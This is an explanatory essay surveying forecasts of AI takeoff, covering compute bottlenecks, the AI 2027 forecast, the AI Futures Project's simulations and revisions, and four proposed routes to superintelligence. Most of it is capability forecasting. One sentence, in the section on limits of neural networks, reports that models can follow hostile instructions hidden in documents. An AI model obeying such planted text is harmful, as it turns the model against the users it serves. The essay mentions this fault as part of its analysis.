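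Neither estimate is strong. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and their headcounts include sales and operations staff. The companies don't publish how much computing power they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that research always used a third as much as training, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024.

That assumption weakens the estimate of −0.10 the most. It means that every company could run the same number of frontier-sized experiments each year, even though the model is supposed to track this number. It also makes research computing a fixed fraction of training computing, which is also among the explanatory variables. The model accounts for 98% of the variation in the data, but a close fit was almost guaranteed.

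### How large do experiments have to be?

Eth and Davidson reply to the objection by arguing that better algorithms let researchers run experiments with less compute. If someone could train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments that once needed a data centre. In the CES formula, each doubling of software would then double both the number of automated researchers and the number of experiments, without any new chips. K and L would rise together, and research would never approach the ceiling.

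Whitfill and Wu's experiment-counting model gives a different result because companies use the same efficiency gains to train larger models. If useful experiments must grow with the best models, their size increases as fast as efficiency improves, and the number of experiments stays the same. So the disagreement is largely about whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

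They sometimes can. OpenAI accurately predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computing power. But Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed ability of this kind leaves the ceiling in place, because it gives researchers a thousand times as many useful experiments once, after which the number stops growing. To avoid the ceiling, automated researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones.

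Automated researchers could also check each experiment for bugs before running it, choose more promising ones, and stop them as soon as the answer was clear. They might spend more time on prompts and tools, which need few large experiments. These are good reasons to expect a speed-up, but some of these methods have a limit, since a researcher who has already removed every bug can't gain more that way.

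*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes the disagreement among experts mainly to weak evidence. An AI company could get better evidence by giving similar research teams different amounts of computing power for a few months and comparing their results. It could then give some of the teams many more automated assistants. That way, researchers would not have to estimate how well labour replaces computing power from a decade of salaries and chip prices.

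### Other possible bottlenecks

People can be a bottleneck too, for as long as AI cannot do every research task. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from 2026, gives the maximum research capacity when computing power is unlimited but people still do some of the tasks:

maximum capacity = L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here L is human labour, α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ, which must be below 1, measures how well extra work on some tasks makes up for too little on others. If σ is 0.5, the maximum is 100 times what people could do alone when AI can do 90% of the tasks, and 10,000 times when it can do 99%. Davidson's 2023 speed-ups fit the same formula, with σ at zero for the smallest and two-thirds for the largest.

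*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that AI research could run short of computing power to train new models or to run the automated researchers. With a fixed number of chips, a company that runs more automated researchers has less computing power left for their experiments.

Training the largest models also takes months, and if each generation has to wait for a full training run, progress cannot speed up indefinitely. A company can avoid this by using part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. With a thirtyfold gain, for example, it could cut the run to a third of its length and still train a model with ten times as much effective compute.

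If the first run takes two months and each later one takes 90% as long as the last, any number of runs will take at most 20 months in total. If each takes 75% as long, the limit is eight months. Davidson estimated that retraining would make the step from fully automated AI research to superhuman AI up to three times as long. Retraining would therefore delay an explosion by months or perhaps years, but it would not prevent one unless training runs stopped getting shorter.

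### The *AI 2027* takeoff forecast

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, used this kind of reasoning to forecast dates. Its technical supplement, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), assumed that a "superhuman coder" would exist by March 2027. This is an AI that does any coding task in AI research as well as a company's best coder but 30 times as fast. The company could run 30 copies per human researcher with 5% of its computing power.

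For each step from there to superintelligence, Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed how long human researchers would take with no help from AI and no extra computing power for training. They then guessed how many times faster software would improve with AI's help, a number they call the progress multiplier. They made these guesses instead of estimating r.

| Milestone | Median date | Time for people alone to reach the next milestone | Progress multiplier |
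|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | 19 years | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 95 years | 250 |
| Superintelligence | April 2028 | – | 2,000 |

The median guesses add up to 118 years of human research. At a constant multiplier of 5, that research would take almost 24 years, so the short takeoff depends on the multiplier rising. If it rises exponentially between the values in the table, the three steps take about five, four and two months. The total is ten months, close to the median of about a year from the full simulation.

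The forecast contains something like the condition that r is above 1. The human-only time grows about fivefold with each step, which represents research getting harder, while the multiplier at the start of each step grows fivefold and then tenfold. AI therefore speeds up research at least as fast as research gets harder, so the steps become shorter.

Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a superhuman coder would speed up coding about a hundredfold, but overall progress only fivefold, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. The multiplier of 25 comes mainly from surveys of AI researchers. For the four-year step, they considered several obstacles. The coder might lack only some extra training, which people would need about two years to provide. If that training took much more computing power, or if the missing skill required a scientific breakthrough,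 people would need about five years.

Four forecasters from FutureSearch gave a median estimate of 0.55 years for this step with AI's help, instead of 0.3.

The larger multipliers are much harder to defend. Each one compares progress with and without AI on the same chips, so the CES ceiling applies directly. With equal weights, a multiplier of 2,000 is possible only if ρ is above about −0.09. If ρ were −0.2, the multiplier could never exceed 32, and the final 95 years of research would take at least three years instead of about two months. If ρ were −1, the same research would take almost half a century.

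Kokotajlo and Lifland's own ranges are also very wide. They gave an 80% chance that superintelligence would arrive between June 2027 and some time after 2100. Their range for the last human-only step runs from 2.4 years to a million years. Although their median takeoff is about one year, it could last three months or more than seventy years. The published scenario has superintelligence arriving in December 2027, four months before the forecast's median of April 2028.

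Some of the forecast's assumptions are cautious. For example, it includes no growth in training compute, although companies would almost certainly keep buying chips. But the March 2027 starting date makes a short takeoff more likely. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that most obstacles that could delay a superhuman researcher would also have delayed the coder, so an early coder suggests that those obstacles are small. That argument is weaker if the coder arrives later. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the forecast with a new model, which puts full automation of coding about three to five years later.

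## December 2025 to August 2026: a simulation from automated coding to superintelligence

*AI 2027* relied on forecasters' direct guesses of how many years people would need for each step to superintelligence. The AI Futures Project's new model simulates the research, so the length of each step follows from assumptions about coding, experiments and research taste. The simulation has three stages. First, AI takes over coding, until there is an Automated Coder (AC). Then AI's research taste improves until it matches the best human researcher's, which makes it a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). In the last stage, AI improves itself without human help until it reaches ASI and eventually whatever limits intelligence has.

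Throughout the simulation, research makes software more efficient, which raises effective compute. More effective compute improves the AI's coding and research taste, which speeds up research. The company's chips and human staff grow outside this loop, along paths the forecasters project from recent trends.

### Automating coding

The first stage was based on measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR gives models coding tasks and records how long skilled people take to do the same tasks. A model's 80% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds 80% of the time. This horizon had been doubling every few months, and the simplest forecast extends that trend until it reaches the horizon an AC would need.

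In the model, the horizon depends on effective compute instead of calendar time, so it grows more slowly if investment in chips slows down and faster if AI speeds up research. The forecast uses data on past horizons and two guesses.

One is the horizon an AC would need. Kokotajlo asked whether a month would be enough or a hundred years would be needed, and in December settled on three years. The other is whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland argues that each doubling should be easier. An AI that beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which a steady exponential never reaches. He also thinks that an AI able to do a hundred-year task already has most of the skills for a 500-year one, whereas going from one-minute to five-minute tasks means learning many new things.

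Small differences in this second guess can change the forecast a great deal. Suppose effective compute grows at a steady rate and each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon then becomes infinite in the time that ten doublings would have taken at the original pace. If each doubling takes only 1% less time, the horizon becomes infinite in the time that a hundred would have taken. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Thomas Kwa, reports that changing this parameter alone can move the AC from 2028 to 2049. Lifland accepts that other people's intuitions could fit the past data about as well and give a much later date.

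### Automating research taste

Two things limit how much full automation of coding speeds up research. First, work done in parallel is partly wasted, so in the model a hundred times as many coders achieve about as much as the original coders working ten times as fast. Second, the supply of chips for experiments is limited. Lifland roughly estimates that even unlimited coding would make research only about 15 times as fast. This is largely a guess, and the forecasters' 90% range runs from 2 to about 200.

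Better taste helps more, because a researcher with five times the taste learns five times as much from the same chips. The model assumes that the best researcher at a company has 3.7 times the taste of the median one, an estimate based mainly on surveys.

The forecasters also needed to know how quickly AI's research taste would move through that human range. Almost nobody had published measurements of it, so they looked at how quickly AI had gone from ordinary to top human performance in other fields and assumed research taste would improve at a similar pace.

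In the simulation, AI replaces every researcher whose research taste is worse than its own, and the company's taste is the average of those who remain. The first replacements make little difference because they remove the weakest researchers. Once AI is better than everyone, the company's taste is the AI's and improves as fast as the AI does. Averaging probably gives too little weight to the best researchers, who choose directions for the whole company, so the model may overstate how much AI adds before it surpasses them.

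### The taste-only singularity

After the SAR, everything depends on whether research keeps accelerating. The forecasters define a taste-only singularity as the case in which better taste is enough to make each doubling of research speed quicker than the last, without more chips or better coding. Three parameters decide whether this happens:

- how much better the best researcher's taste is than the median researcher's
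- how quickly AI's taste improves as effective compute grows
- how quickly new ideas get harder to find

The first two combine into a number, m, and the third is β, as in the growth equation for software. A tenfold gain in software efficiency makes taste 10^m times as good but requires 10^β times as much cumulative research. The forecasters estimate β by running the model over the past decade or so of AI progress. With Lifland's median settings, m is 0.248 and β is 0.315. Progress therefore slows down, because a tenfold gain makes taste about 1.8 times as good but requires about 2.1 times as much research.

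In Forethought's simple model, doubling software efficiency doubles the number of automated researchers. In this simulation, the same doubling raises the value of research by only 19%, because extra researchers soon run short of experiments and only their research taste matters.

The length of each doubling follows from m and β. Each doubling of taste needs 2^(β/m) times as much research as the doubling before it, but the research goes twice as fast. The ratio of successive doubling times is therefore:

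b = 2^(β/m) ÷ 2 = 2^(β/m − 1)

With m at 0.248 and β at 0.315, each doubling needs 2.4 times as much research as the last. Because that research is done at twice the speed, the doubling takes 1.2 times as long. The AI Futures Project calculates that the equivalent ratio in *AI 2027* was about 0.7.

Those two ratios lead to very different takeoffs. This table assumes that the first doubling takes three months. Ten doublings make research about a thousand times as fast. The 400-fold rise in *AI 2027* between the superhuman coder and superintelligence would take between eight and nine doublings.

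| Each doubling takes | Time for ten doublings | Time for the tenth alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 times as long as the last | about 10 months | 4 days |
| as long as the last | 30 months | 3 months |
| 1.2 times as long as the last | 6.5 years | 15 months |

In 38% of the December simulations, the ratio was below 1, so taste alone was enough for acceleration. In 17%, it was below 0.7, which is at least as aggressive as in *AI 2027*.

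Growing compute shortens the slow cases. If new chips made research another 20% faster during each doubling, they would exactly cancel the slowdown in the table's last row, and ten doublings would take 30 months instead of 6.5 years. More chips also allow larger training runs, which improve taste directly. A company can therefore reach ASI within a few years even if software progress alone would never have taken off.

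### The takeoff in December 2025

With Lifland's settings, 26% of simulations go from automated coding to superintelligence in less than a year and 43% in less than three. His own forecasts were 30% and 60%. He thought the model's takeoff was too slow, mainly because it omits AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. These take longer to improve than software, so they matter more over three years than over one. A company with a huge supply of automated researchers could also switch to lines of research that need fewer experiments. Lifland expected the model's unknown mistakes to make its takeoff too fast, but he gave more weight to the reasons it was too slow.

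For the first stage, he adjusted in the opposite direction because he feared unknown errors and shortages of training data. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), he put the AC about a year and a half later than the model did, but put TED-AI, the system that matches top experts at nearly everything, a year and a half earlier. Together, these adjustments cut the gap between the two median dates by three years. He made this very large correction by judgment, relying little on the model for the length of the takeoff.

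Subtracting one median date from another also gives the wrong takeoff time. Lifland told AXRP that his medians for AC and TED-AI were about three years apart, but that his median for the time between them was about 1.25 years. Both the wait for an AC and the step after it have a small chance of lasting decades. Adding two such skewed distributions gives a total whose median is later than the sum of their medians. In the same interview, which predates the April revision, he gave a median of two years from AC to ASI and an 80th percentile of about ten years.

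Kokotajlo's median takeoff was about one year. He too trusted the model less on takeoff than on the date of the AC. In the simulations, an early AC usually comes with a fast takeoff, because both happen when progress needs relatively little compute and research. Kokotajlo wasn't sure this is right, because if the AC comes late, companies will have far more chips by then, and those chips could let whatever method finally works improve very quickly.

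### Corrections to *AI 2027*

With the forecasters' median settings, one version of the *AI 2027* model had predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027. The new model put the same milestone in December 2031. The AI Futures Project divides the five years as follows:

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates of several parameters, mostly for the growth of time horizons | 1 year |
| Less help from AI before it fully automates coding | 2 years |
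| Slower growth in the leading company's chips and staff | 1 year |
| Counting the chips that experiments need | 1 year |

The two-year change corrects a mistake about diminishing returns. In the old model, if AI made researchers twice as productive, software improved twice as fast for as long as they stayed that productive. But faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the growth rate doubles at first and then falls back towards its old level unless AI's help keeps increasing.

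The old model also overestimated the speed-up from AI systems between the present and the superhuman coder. It assumed that an AI halfway to the superhuman coder in effective compute, on a logarithmic scale, would provide half the final speed-up, also on a logarithmic scale. If the final speed-up is fivefold, the speed-up at the halfway point would be more than twofold. About half of this overestimate came from a programming bug, and the rest from an optimistic choice of method.

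New evidence accounted for less of the difference. Within the first row of the table, 0.6 years came from time horizons growing more slowly than the forecasters had expected. If they had compared the new model with the old model's exponential version, which predicted September 2028, the total difference would have been about three and a quarter years.

The forecasters' own expectations changed less, because neither had simply adopted the old model's dates. Lifland had already forecast the superhuman coder for 2030. His median for human-expert-level AI moved from 2031 to the start of 2035, and Kokotajlo's moved from 2028 to the end of 2030. Lifland credited outside critics, including Peter Johnson and a blogger known as titotal, with finding some of the problems.

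The corrections also slowed the takeoff. *AI 2027* implicitly assumed a rate at which AI's research taste would improve, and the comparison with other fields gave a lower one. The lower rate accounts for most of the difference between ratios of 0.7 and 1.2.

### How fast reality moved

In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's first months with what had happened. For each measure, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated how much progress had occurred relative to the scenario. Overall progress was about 65% of the predicted pace. More data had raised that estimate to about 75% by July, and in August they gave a range of 70% to 90%.

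The individual measures varied widely. *AI 2027* had predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. AI's contribution to research speed was behind schedule, mainly because the forecasters had since lowered their estimate of its starting level.

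Time horizons grew at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the original model, but at only 66% of the pace of the curve the forecasters published, which contained an error.

Even the overall figure depends on how one combines the predictions. Averaging over categories gives between 58% and 66%, while averaging over individual predictions gives 75%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the first method.

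Forecasters outside the project also had a mixed record for 2025. Epoch AI analysed a survey of 421 people, most of them early in their careers and expecting AI to overtake people soon. Their median forecasts were close on most AI research benchmarks but less accurate on AI's effects in the world. They expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They also greatly overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem.

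At 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff it placed in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 to allow for slower growth in chips and staff. The grading gives some support for the start of that range but very little for its length, because the graded predictions cover a period when people still did most of the research. They don't show that a later takeoff would take proportionally longer.

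### From task lengths to coding speed

In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the forecasts again, moving Kokotajlo's median for the AC from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR had revised its measurements, and new models had continued the fast trend of recent years. Kokotajlo now estimated that time horizons were doubling every four months, and Lifland every four and a half, instead of every five and a half.

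Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the horizon an AC would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, though it had not reached that horizon itself. On an exponential trend with four-month doublings, this change brings the AC forward by about six months.

By August the forecasters had a better way to set the target. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. It also used AI companies' revenue, and kept time horizons as a third method. Uplift is more clearly connected to the automated coder (AC), since an AI that could replace all the coders should also speed them up enormously if they stayed.

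The simplest version assumes that the extra speed, which is uplift minus 1, doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was already making engineers twice as fast, that the extra speed was doubling every five months and that an AC would correspond to an uplift of 20. The extra speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026, so the AC arrives in May 2028.

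If the AC required an uplift of 32 instead of 20, it would arrive only about three and a half months later. Uncertainty about the target therefore matters much less than it did with time horizons. The present uplift matters more, and the evidence conflicts. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, although METR thought this was too low because developers who found AI useful were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4. Starting from 1.04 would delay the AC until about 2030, while starting from 4 would bring it forward to autumn 2027.

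The full model combined the three methods, and each forecaster then adjusted the result. They gave these dates for the AC:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All three assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown.

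For Kokotajlo, the three methods gave nearly the same date, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. This agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the same person chose the inputs for all three methods and the methods share a single model of how effective compute grows. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but they acknowledge that they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing.

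The August version also adds the assumption that a better algorithm helps only after the company has trained a new model with it, which makes takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. Halstead also assumed a 25% chance that unknown delays would stretch the step from AC to TED-AI to at least six months. To allow for AI's effect on chip production, he capped many of the longest takeoffs at ten, five or two years.

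New evidence on research taste pointed the other way. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on tasks with checkable answers. Lifland raised his estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3 on the simulation's scale. He also raised his estimate of the ratio of the best researcher's taste to the median researcher's from 3.7 to 4.

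The takeoff is very sensitive to these seemingly small changes. If β stays at 0.315, each doubling takes about 1.07 times as long as the one before, rather than 1.2 times, and the ten doublings take less than three and a half years instead of 6.5. Kokotajlo's estimate for the improvement of taste was already 3. Combined with a researcher ratio of 4, it means that each doubling takes about 0.9 times as long as the one before, and the ten doublings take 19 months. Much of the disagreement about whether taste alone could cause an explosion is therefore about one rate of improvement, which researchers have only begun to measure.

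### The weakest links

A separate, simpler model by Kwa at METR roughly supports the forecast for the first stage. It has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and uses neither time horizons nor research taste. It still predicts a median date of late 2032 for AI doing 99% of AI research and development, and research output 300 to 3,000 times as high by 2035. Its inputs are also educated guesses, and Kwa spent only about 15 hours on it. But the forecast that AI will do nearly all of this work by the early or mid-2030s does not seem to depend on the AI Futures Model's more elaborate assumptions.

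Nobody has checked the takeoff in the same way, because Kwa deliberately left it out of his model. The AI Futures Model has to extrapolate from differences in taste among human researchers to levels far beyond any person's. If the best researcher has 3.7 times the taste of the median, a superintelligent AI researcher, three times as far above the median, would have 3.7³, or about 50 times. A survey with 12 responses gives some support for this pattern within the human range. Nobody knows whether anything could learn 50 times as much from an experiment as an ordinary researcher does, although the model does slow the growth of taste as it nears an assumed limit.

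Data could be another obstacle. The model assumes that training data improves in step with algorithms. This is plausible for coding, where a program can generate problems and check the answers, but less so for work such as running a company, where the results of a decision may take years to appear. Lifland expects that modelling data would make the predicted date of the AC a little later.

The simulation is roughest at its last step, from AI research to everything else. It models only coding and research taste, so the forecasters guess how far an AI's taste must rise above the SAR's before it has the general abilities of TED-AI. That guess is among the inputs that most affect the time from AC to ASI. A superhuman researcher might quickly find ways to teach itself law or management, and general ability would then follow within months. But if those skills require years of experience in real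 firms and courtrooms, ASI could come long after the simulated AI has surpassed every human researcher.

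## June 2026: four routes from AGI to superintelligence and what could block them

The AI Futures Model simulates one route to superintelligence, in which AI takes over AI research and improves itself. Genewein and colleagues published a broader survey of four routes in June 2026 and revised it in November. All four start from AGI at the median human level and end at a system that outperforms tens of thousands of experts.

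| Route | What would happen | Main unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Developers keep adding computing power, data and larger models | How much ability each increase buys |
| Paradigm shifts | Researchers find better designs or better ways for AI to learn | What they will find, and when |
| Groups of agents | Many AGIs work together and achieve more than any one of them could | Which problems suit groups, and how to organise them |
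| Recursive improvement | AI does more and more of the research that produces better AI | Whether the gains accelerate or fade |

Developers can pursue all four routes at once, and progress on one usually helps the others. A more efficient algorithm lets the same chips run a larger model or more copies of the current one. More copies can do more research, which may produce the next algorithm. The gains also multiply, so if a company triples its chips in a year and a new algorithm halves the computation each copy needs, the company can run six times as many copies. If scaling stops yielding worthwhile gains, developers have more reason to look for a new paradigm.

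An obstacle on one route therefore doesn't necessarily stop progress. But the routes share inputs, so their chances of success are not independent. A shortage of chips or electricity would hold back larger models, limit the number of agents and delay experiments at the same time.

Genewein and colleagues give no date for ASI. Of the four routes, only scaling has a record that forecasters can extrapolate, and progress on every route depends on how fast AI's contribution to research grows compared with how fast research gets harder. If AI's contribution grows by 50% a year and the difficulty by 40%, research speeds up by about 7% a year and its pace doubles in ten years. If the two rates are swapped, the pace halves in ten years. Both rates are hard to measure early on, and either could change later.

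They make no firm forecast, but they say the possibility of reaching ASI "within the next decade or two" cannot easily be dismissed. They think AI is unlikely to reach the human level and stop there, since several obstacles would have to be hard limits at once. With low confidence, they expect AI either to stall before AGI or to pass fairly smoothly into a weak form of ASI, unless recursive improvement makes the step much faster. Genewein's November essay, *What comes after AGI?* (2026), keeps the same four routes.

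### Would more compute be enough?

Larger models trained on more data with more computing power have usually been better, often by a predictable amount. The simplest plan for reaching ASI is to keep increasing all three.

One argument that this would work treats intelligence as search. Learning is a search through possible explanations of the data, and planning is a search through possible courses of action. More computing power allows more search, so it should produce more intelligence. The computer scientist Richard Sutton made a related point in his 2019 "bitter lesson", that general methods that exploit computing power tend to beat methods built on human expertise. The argument holds in theory, because some programs approach AIXI, the top scorer on the Legg-Hutter scale, as they get more computing power.

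In practice, brute-force search fails on almost everything except toy problems. A typical chess position allows about 35 moves, so looking one move further ahead takes about 35 times as much computation. At the recent rate, effective compute grows a thousandfold in three years, but that would let a brute-force program look less than two moves further ahead. Strong chess programs examine only lines that look promising and estimate who is winning without playing the game out. Most of the gains in AI have come from shortcuts like these.

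However, a shortcut that narrows a search by making an assumption also rules out some answers, and a longer search may never recover them. Genewein and colleagues therefore expect any given design to reach diminishing returns, after which somebody has to change it. They see a similar pattern in current models, whose answers improve for a while with more time to think about a question and then level off.

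More computing power can also run more copies of an AGI, even if no copy becomes more intelligent. Suppose a company can run 100,000 copies of its first AGI. If effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year, the company could run a billion copies after four years. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate by MacAskill and Moorhouse that the AI population could grow 25-fold a year. At that rate, reaching a billion would take just under three years. Each copy might also think many times faster than a person. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to argue that such a population would not be superintelligent. For them, the main question about scaling is whether the world can keep supplying the money, chips and energy.

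A much smaller population could supply enough hours of work. In one year, 200,000 copies working at human speed would work as many hours as 20,000 experts do in ten years. Matching the quality of the experts' work would be harder. A median person can't do an expert's job in many fields, and 200,000 median people might not manage it either. Copies of the first AGI would be a better workforce than median people, because it would already be superhuman at many tasks. But the copies would all have the same weaknesses, and adding more of them would not fix that.

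### What digital minds gain from more compute

An AI benefits more from faster computers than people do, because its mind runs on them. A faster chip lets it read, think and write faster, and more memory lets it work with more of a project at once. Its owner can also pause it, back it up or move it to better hardware.

Copying also makes expertise faster to reproduce. Each human specialist takes decades to raise and train. Once a company has trained an AI specialist, it can start ten thousand copies the same afternoon, each with everything the original has learned, and shut them down when the work is finished.

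Copies can also share what they learn later. Suppose a thousand copies each spend a day on different work. The company can calculate how each copy's experience should change the model's parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned, and apply the average change to every copy. Each copy then benefits from almost three years of experience. This works only among copies with the same design, but systems with different designs can still exchange text.

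Learning from others' experience can mislead a model. Suppose it is trained on transcripts in which doctors prescribe a drug after seeing a scan that the transcripts leave out. It learns that the prescription goes with a positive scan, so when it later prescribes the drug itself, it may treat its own decision as evidence that the patient has the disease. Genewein and colleagues call such errors self-delusions, and pooling more transcripts would not fix them.

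Biological minds may have advantages too. Analogue hardware such as the brain could in principle use less energy than digital hardware. Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher, argues that people have to form compact ideas about the world because they can take in and express so little information per second. A machine that can transmit whole libraries has less need for compact ideas, so it may never learn to form them.

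### Extending today's methods or replacing them

Developers currently start by training a large transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict human-made data. They then train it further, increasingly on artificial tasks, and this second stage has begun to use more computing power than the first. After training, the parameters stay fixed. Genewein and colleagues report fairly broad agreement that this method is not enough for AGI.

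Researchers are already working on the best-known gaps. One is continual learning, the ability to keep learning on the job, which is difficult because training a network on new work can overwrite old skills. Another is long memory. A standard transformer compares every word with every other, so a text ten times as long takes a hundred times as many comparisons. Newer designs make computation grow only in proportion to the length, and a model can also look things up in an external store. Researchers are also trying to build world models, internal simulations in which a system can test a plan before acting.

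Genewein and colleagues count all of these as extensions of the current paradigm. Pethokoukis (2026), in *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence*, quotes DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis as saying that AGI may need "one or two more big breakthroughs". Hassabis's examples are continual learning, better memory, more efficient use of context, and long-term planning. Large research teams are already pursuing most of these, and he still expects AGI in 2030, give or take a year.

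There is also an argument that developers might reach ASI by extending the current approach, without meeting a fundamental theoretical barrier. AIXI combines an ideal predictor with planning. A network that learns to predict an enormous variety of data roughly approximates that predictor, and developers can add planning on top. Genewein and colleagues consider this argument neither complete nor conclusive, and serious shortcomings in the current approach could still come to light in the near future.

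A replacement would be a larger change, such as a completely new architecture, a different way of training, or analogue chips that work more like neurons. Forecasters can't extrapolate a trend in such inventions. Researchers will probably look hardest for one when the current methods stall, but nobody knows when that will be or how much data or electricity the new method would need. It might need only a hundredth of the training data, but it could also require new factories.

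A good replacement for the transformer could also go unnoticed for years, because its advantage may appear only in very large models, which a company would have to build with chips and software designed for transformers. Pethokoukis remarks that counting on big breakthroughs isn't much of a strategy. But uncertainty about when they will come can shorten a forecast as well as lengthen it, because a sudden gain in efficiency would immediately apply to all the chips already installed.

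### Better code and better data

The growth models of 2025 focus on AI that finds better algorithms. Genewein and colleagues call this genetic improvement because they liken an AI's code to genes. The code determines how efficiently a system turns data and computing power into ability. AI systems already contribute, for example by tuning training settings and helping to design chips. DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has found new algorithms by using a language model to guide a search through possible programs.

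People have become far more capable over the last few thousand years through books, tools and schools, even though their genes have changed little. AI can improve in this cultural way too, by producing data such as proofs, simulators and notes that can help the next system start where the last one stopped. Groups of AIs might also improve through specialisation, as human societies have.

AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go, is the clearest example of improvement through data:

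1. A neural network looks at a position, suggests promising moves and estimates who will win.
2. A search program uses these suggestions to explore many continuations, and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice.
3. AlphaZero plays games against itself this way and records the chosen moves and the winners.
4. Training teaches the network to predict those moves and winners, so its first guesses come closer to what the search had found.
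5. The next round of search starts from better guesses and finds better moves still.

AlphaZero became superhuman without any change to its code. Developers can do something similar with a language model by letting it work on a problem for a long time, keeping the best answers and training the next model to produce them directly. This is one way training data could improve in step with algorithms, which is an assumption of the AI Futures Model.

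Some of these gains don't need a training run. A useful tool or proof added to a shared store can help every copy the same day.

AlphaZero's loop worked partly because the rules of each game determine exactly who won. Most work has no equally clear test of success. Genewein and colleagues cite evidence that a model trained naively on its own output stops improving or gets worse, because it repeats its mistakes along with its successes. AlphaZero's progress also levelled off eventually, even though it had a clear test.

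### Data, money and electricity

Developers will run out of high-quality human text later this decade, by one estimate. This "data wall" would hinder scaling most, because larger models need more data to learn from. Developers could respond with the AlphaZero method, with simulations, or with agents that learn by acting. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent learned from a huge set of automatically generated tasks. The supply of such data grows with computing power, so Genewein and colleagues think the data wall may only slow scaling. Their argument is most convincing for programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. A shortage of text would be much less of an obstacle to running more copies of an already trained model, and it would make methods that learn from less data more valuable.

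Money and energy are a broader problem. At the recent growth rate of 2.5 times a year, spending on AI hardware would rise almost a hundredfold in five years. Electricity, chip production and suitable sites would have to keep up. So would the connections between chips, because chips can spend much of their time waiting for data. Revenue from AI could pay for some of the expansion, and greater efficiency could make some of it unnecessary.

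If money or electricity ran short, scaling would slow first, and progress through large groups of agents would slow soon after. Algorithmic progress would slow less, although researchers would still need chips for experiments, the bottleneck Whitfill and Wu studied. Even if the best models stopped improving, the cost of running them could keep falling. Genewein and colleagues call this cognitive industrialisation, in which automated thinking becomes a cheap, standardised service. That could transform the economy without producing a superintelligence.

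### Limits of neural networks and the abstraction barrier

Some faults in current models may come from the way they learn. Models state falsehoods confidently, perhaps because their training data doesn't mark how certain each statement is. They can also follow hostile instructions hidden in a document. Both faults have become less severe with each generation, which suggests that extending the current design may be enough to fix them. If the faults proved permanent, scaling would stall, and so would improvement that only adds data to the same design. If this happened before AI reached human level, there would also be no AGIs to form groups. A new paradigm could still replace the current one, and AI short of AGI could help researchers look for it.

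Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, proposes a more specific limit, the abstraction barrier. Today's models learn from ideas people have already put into words. They can combine those ideas very well, but they may be unable to form a fundamentally new one from raw observations. Genewein and colleagues imagine training a modern model on as much text as is used now, but with only the scientific knowledge available before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model would work out general relativity, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

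They are probably right, but a person who had read only pre-Newtonian science wouldn't have got there either, because it took people more than two centuries of mathematics and experiments after Newton. The example shows how much one discovery depends on earlier ones, and is little evidence of a limit peculiar to AI. Hassabis has suggested the fairer test of giving an AI the information Einstein had in the early 1900s and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity. In 2025 he thought it clearly wouldn't.

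If the barrier exists, neither larger versions of today's models nor data that only rearranges existing concepts would overcome it. A system that learns from cameras and instruments might, but it would have to test its ideas with experiments, and faster computers don't speed up chemical reactions or biological processes. Self-improvement would then move only as fast as those experiments wherever it needed a new idea about the physical world.

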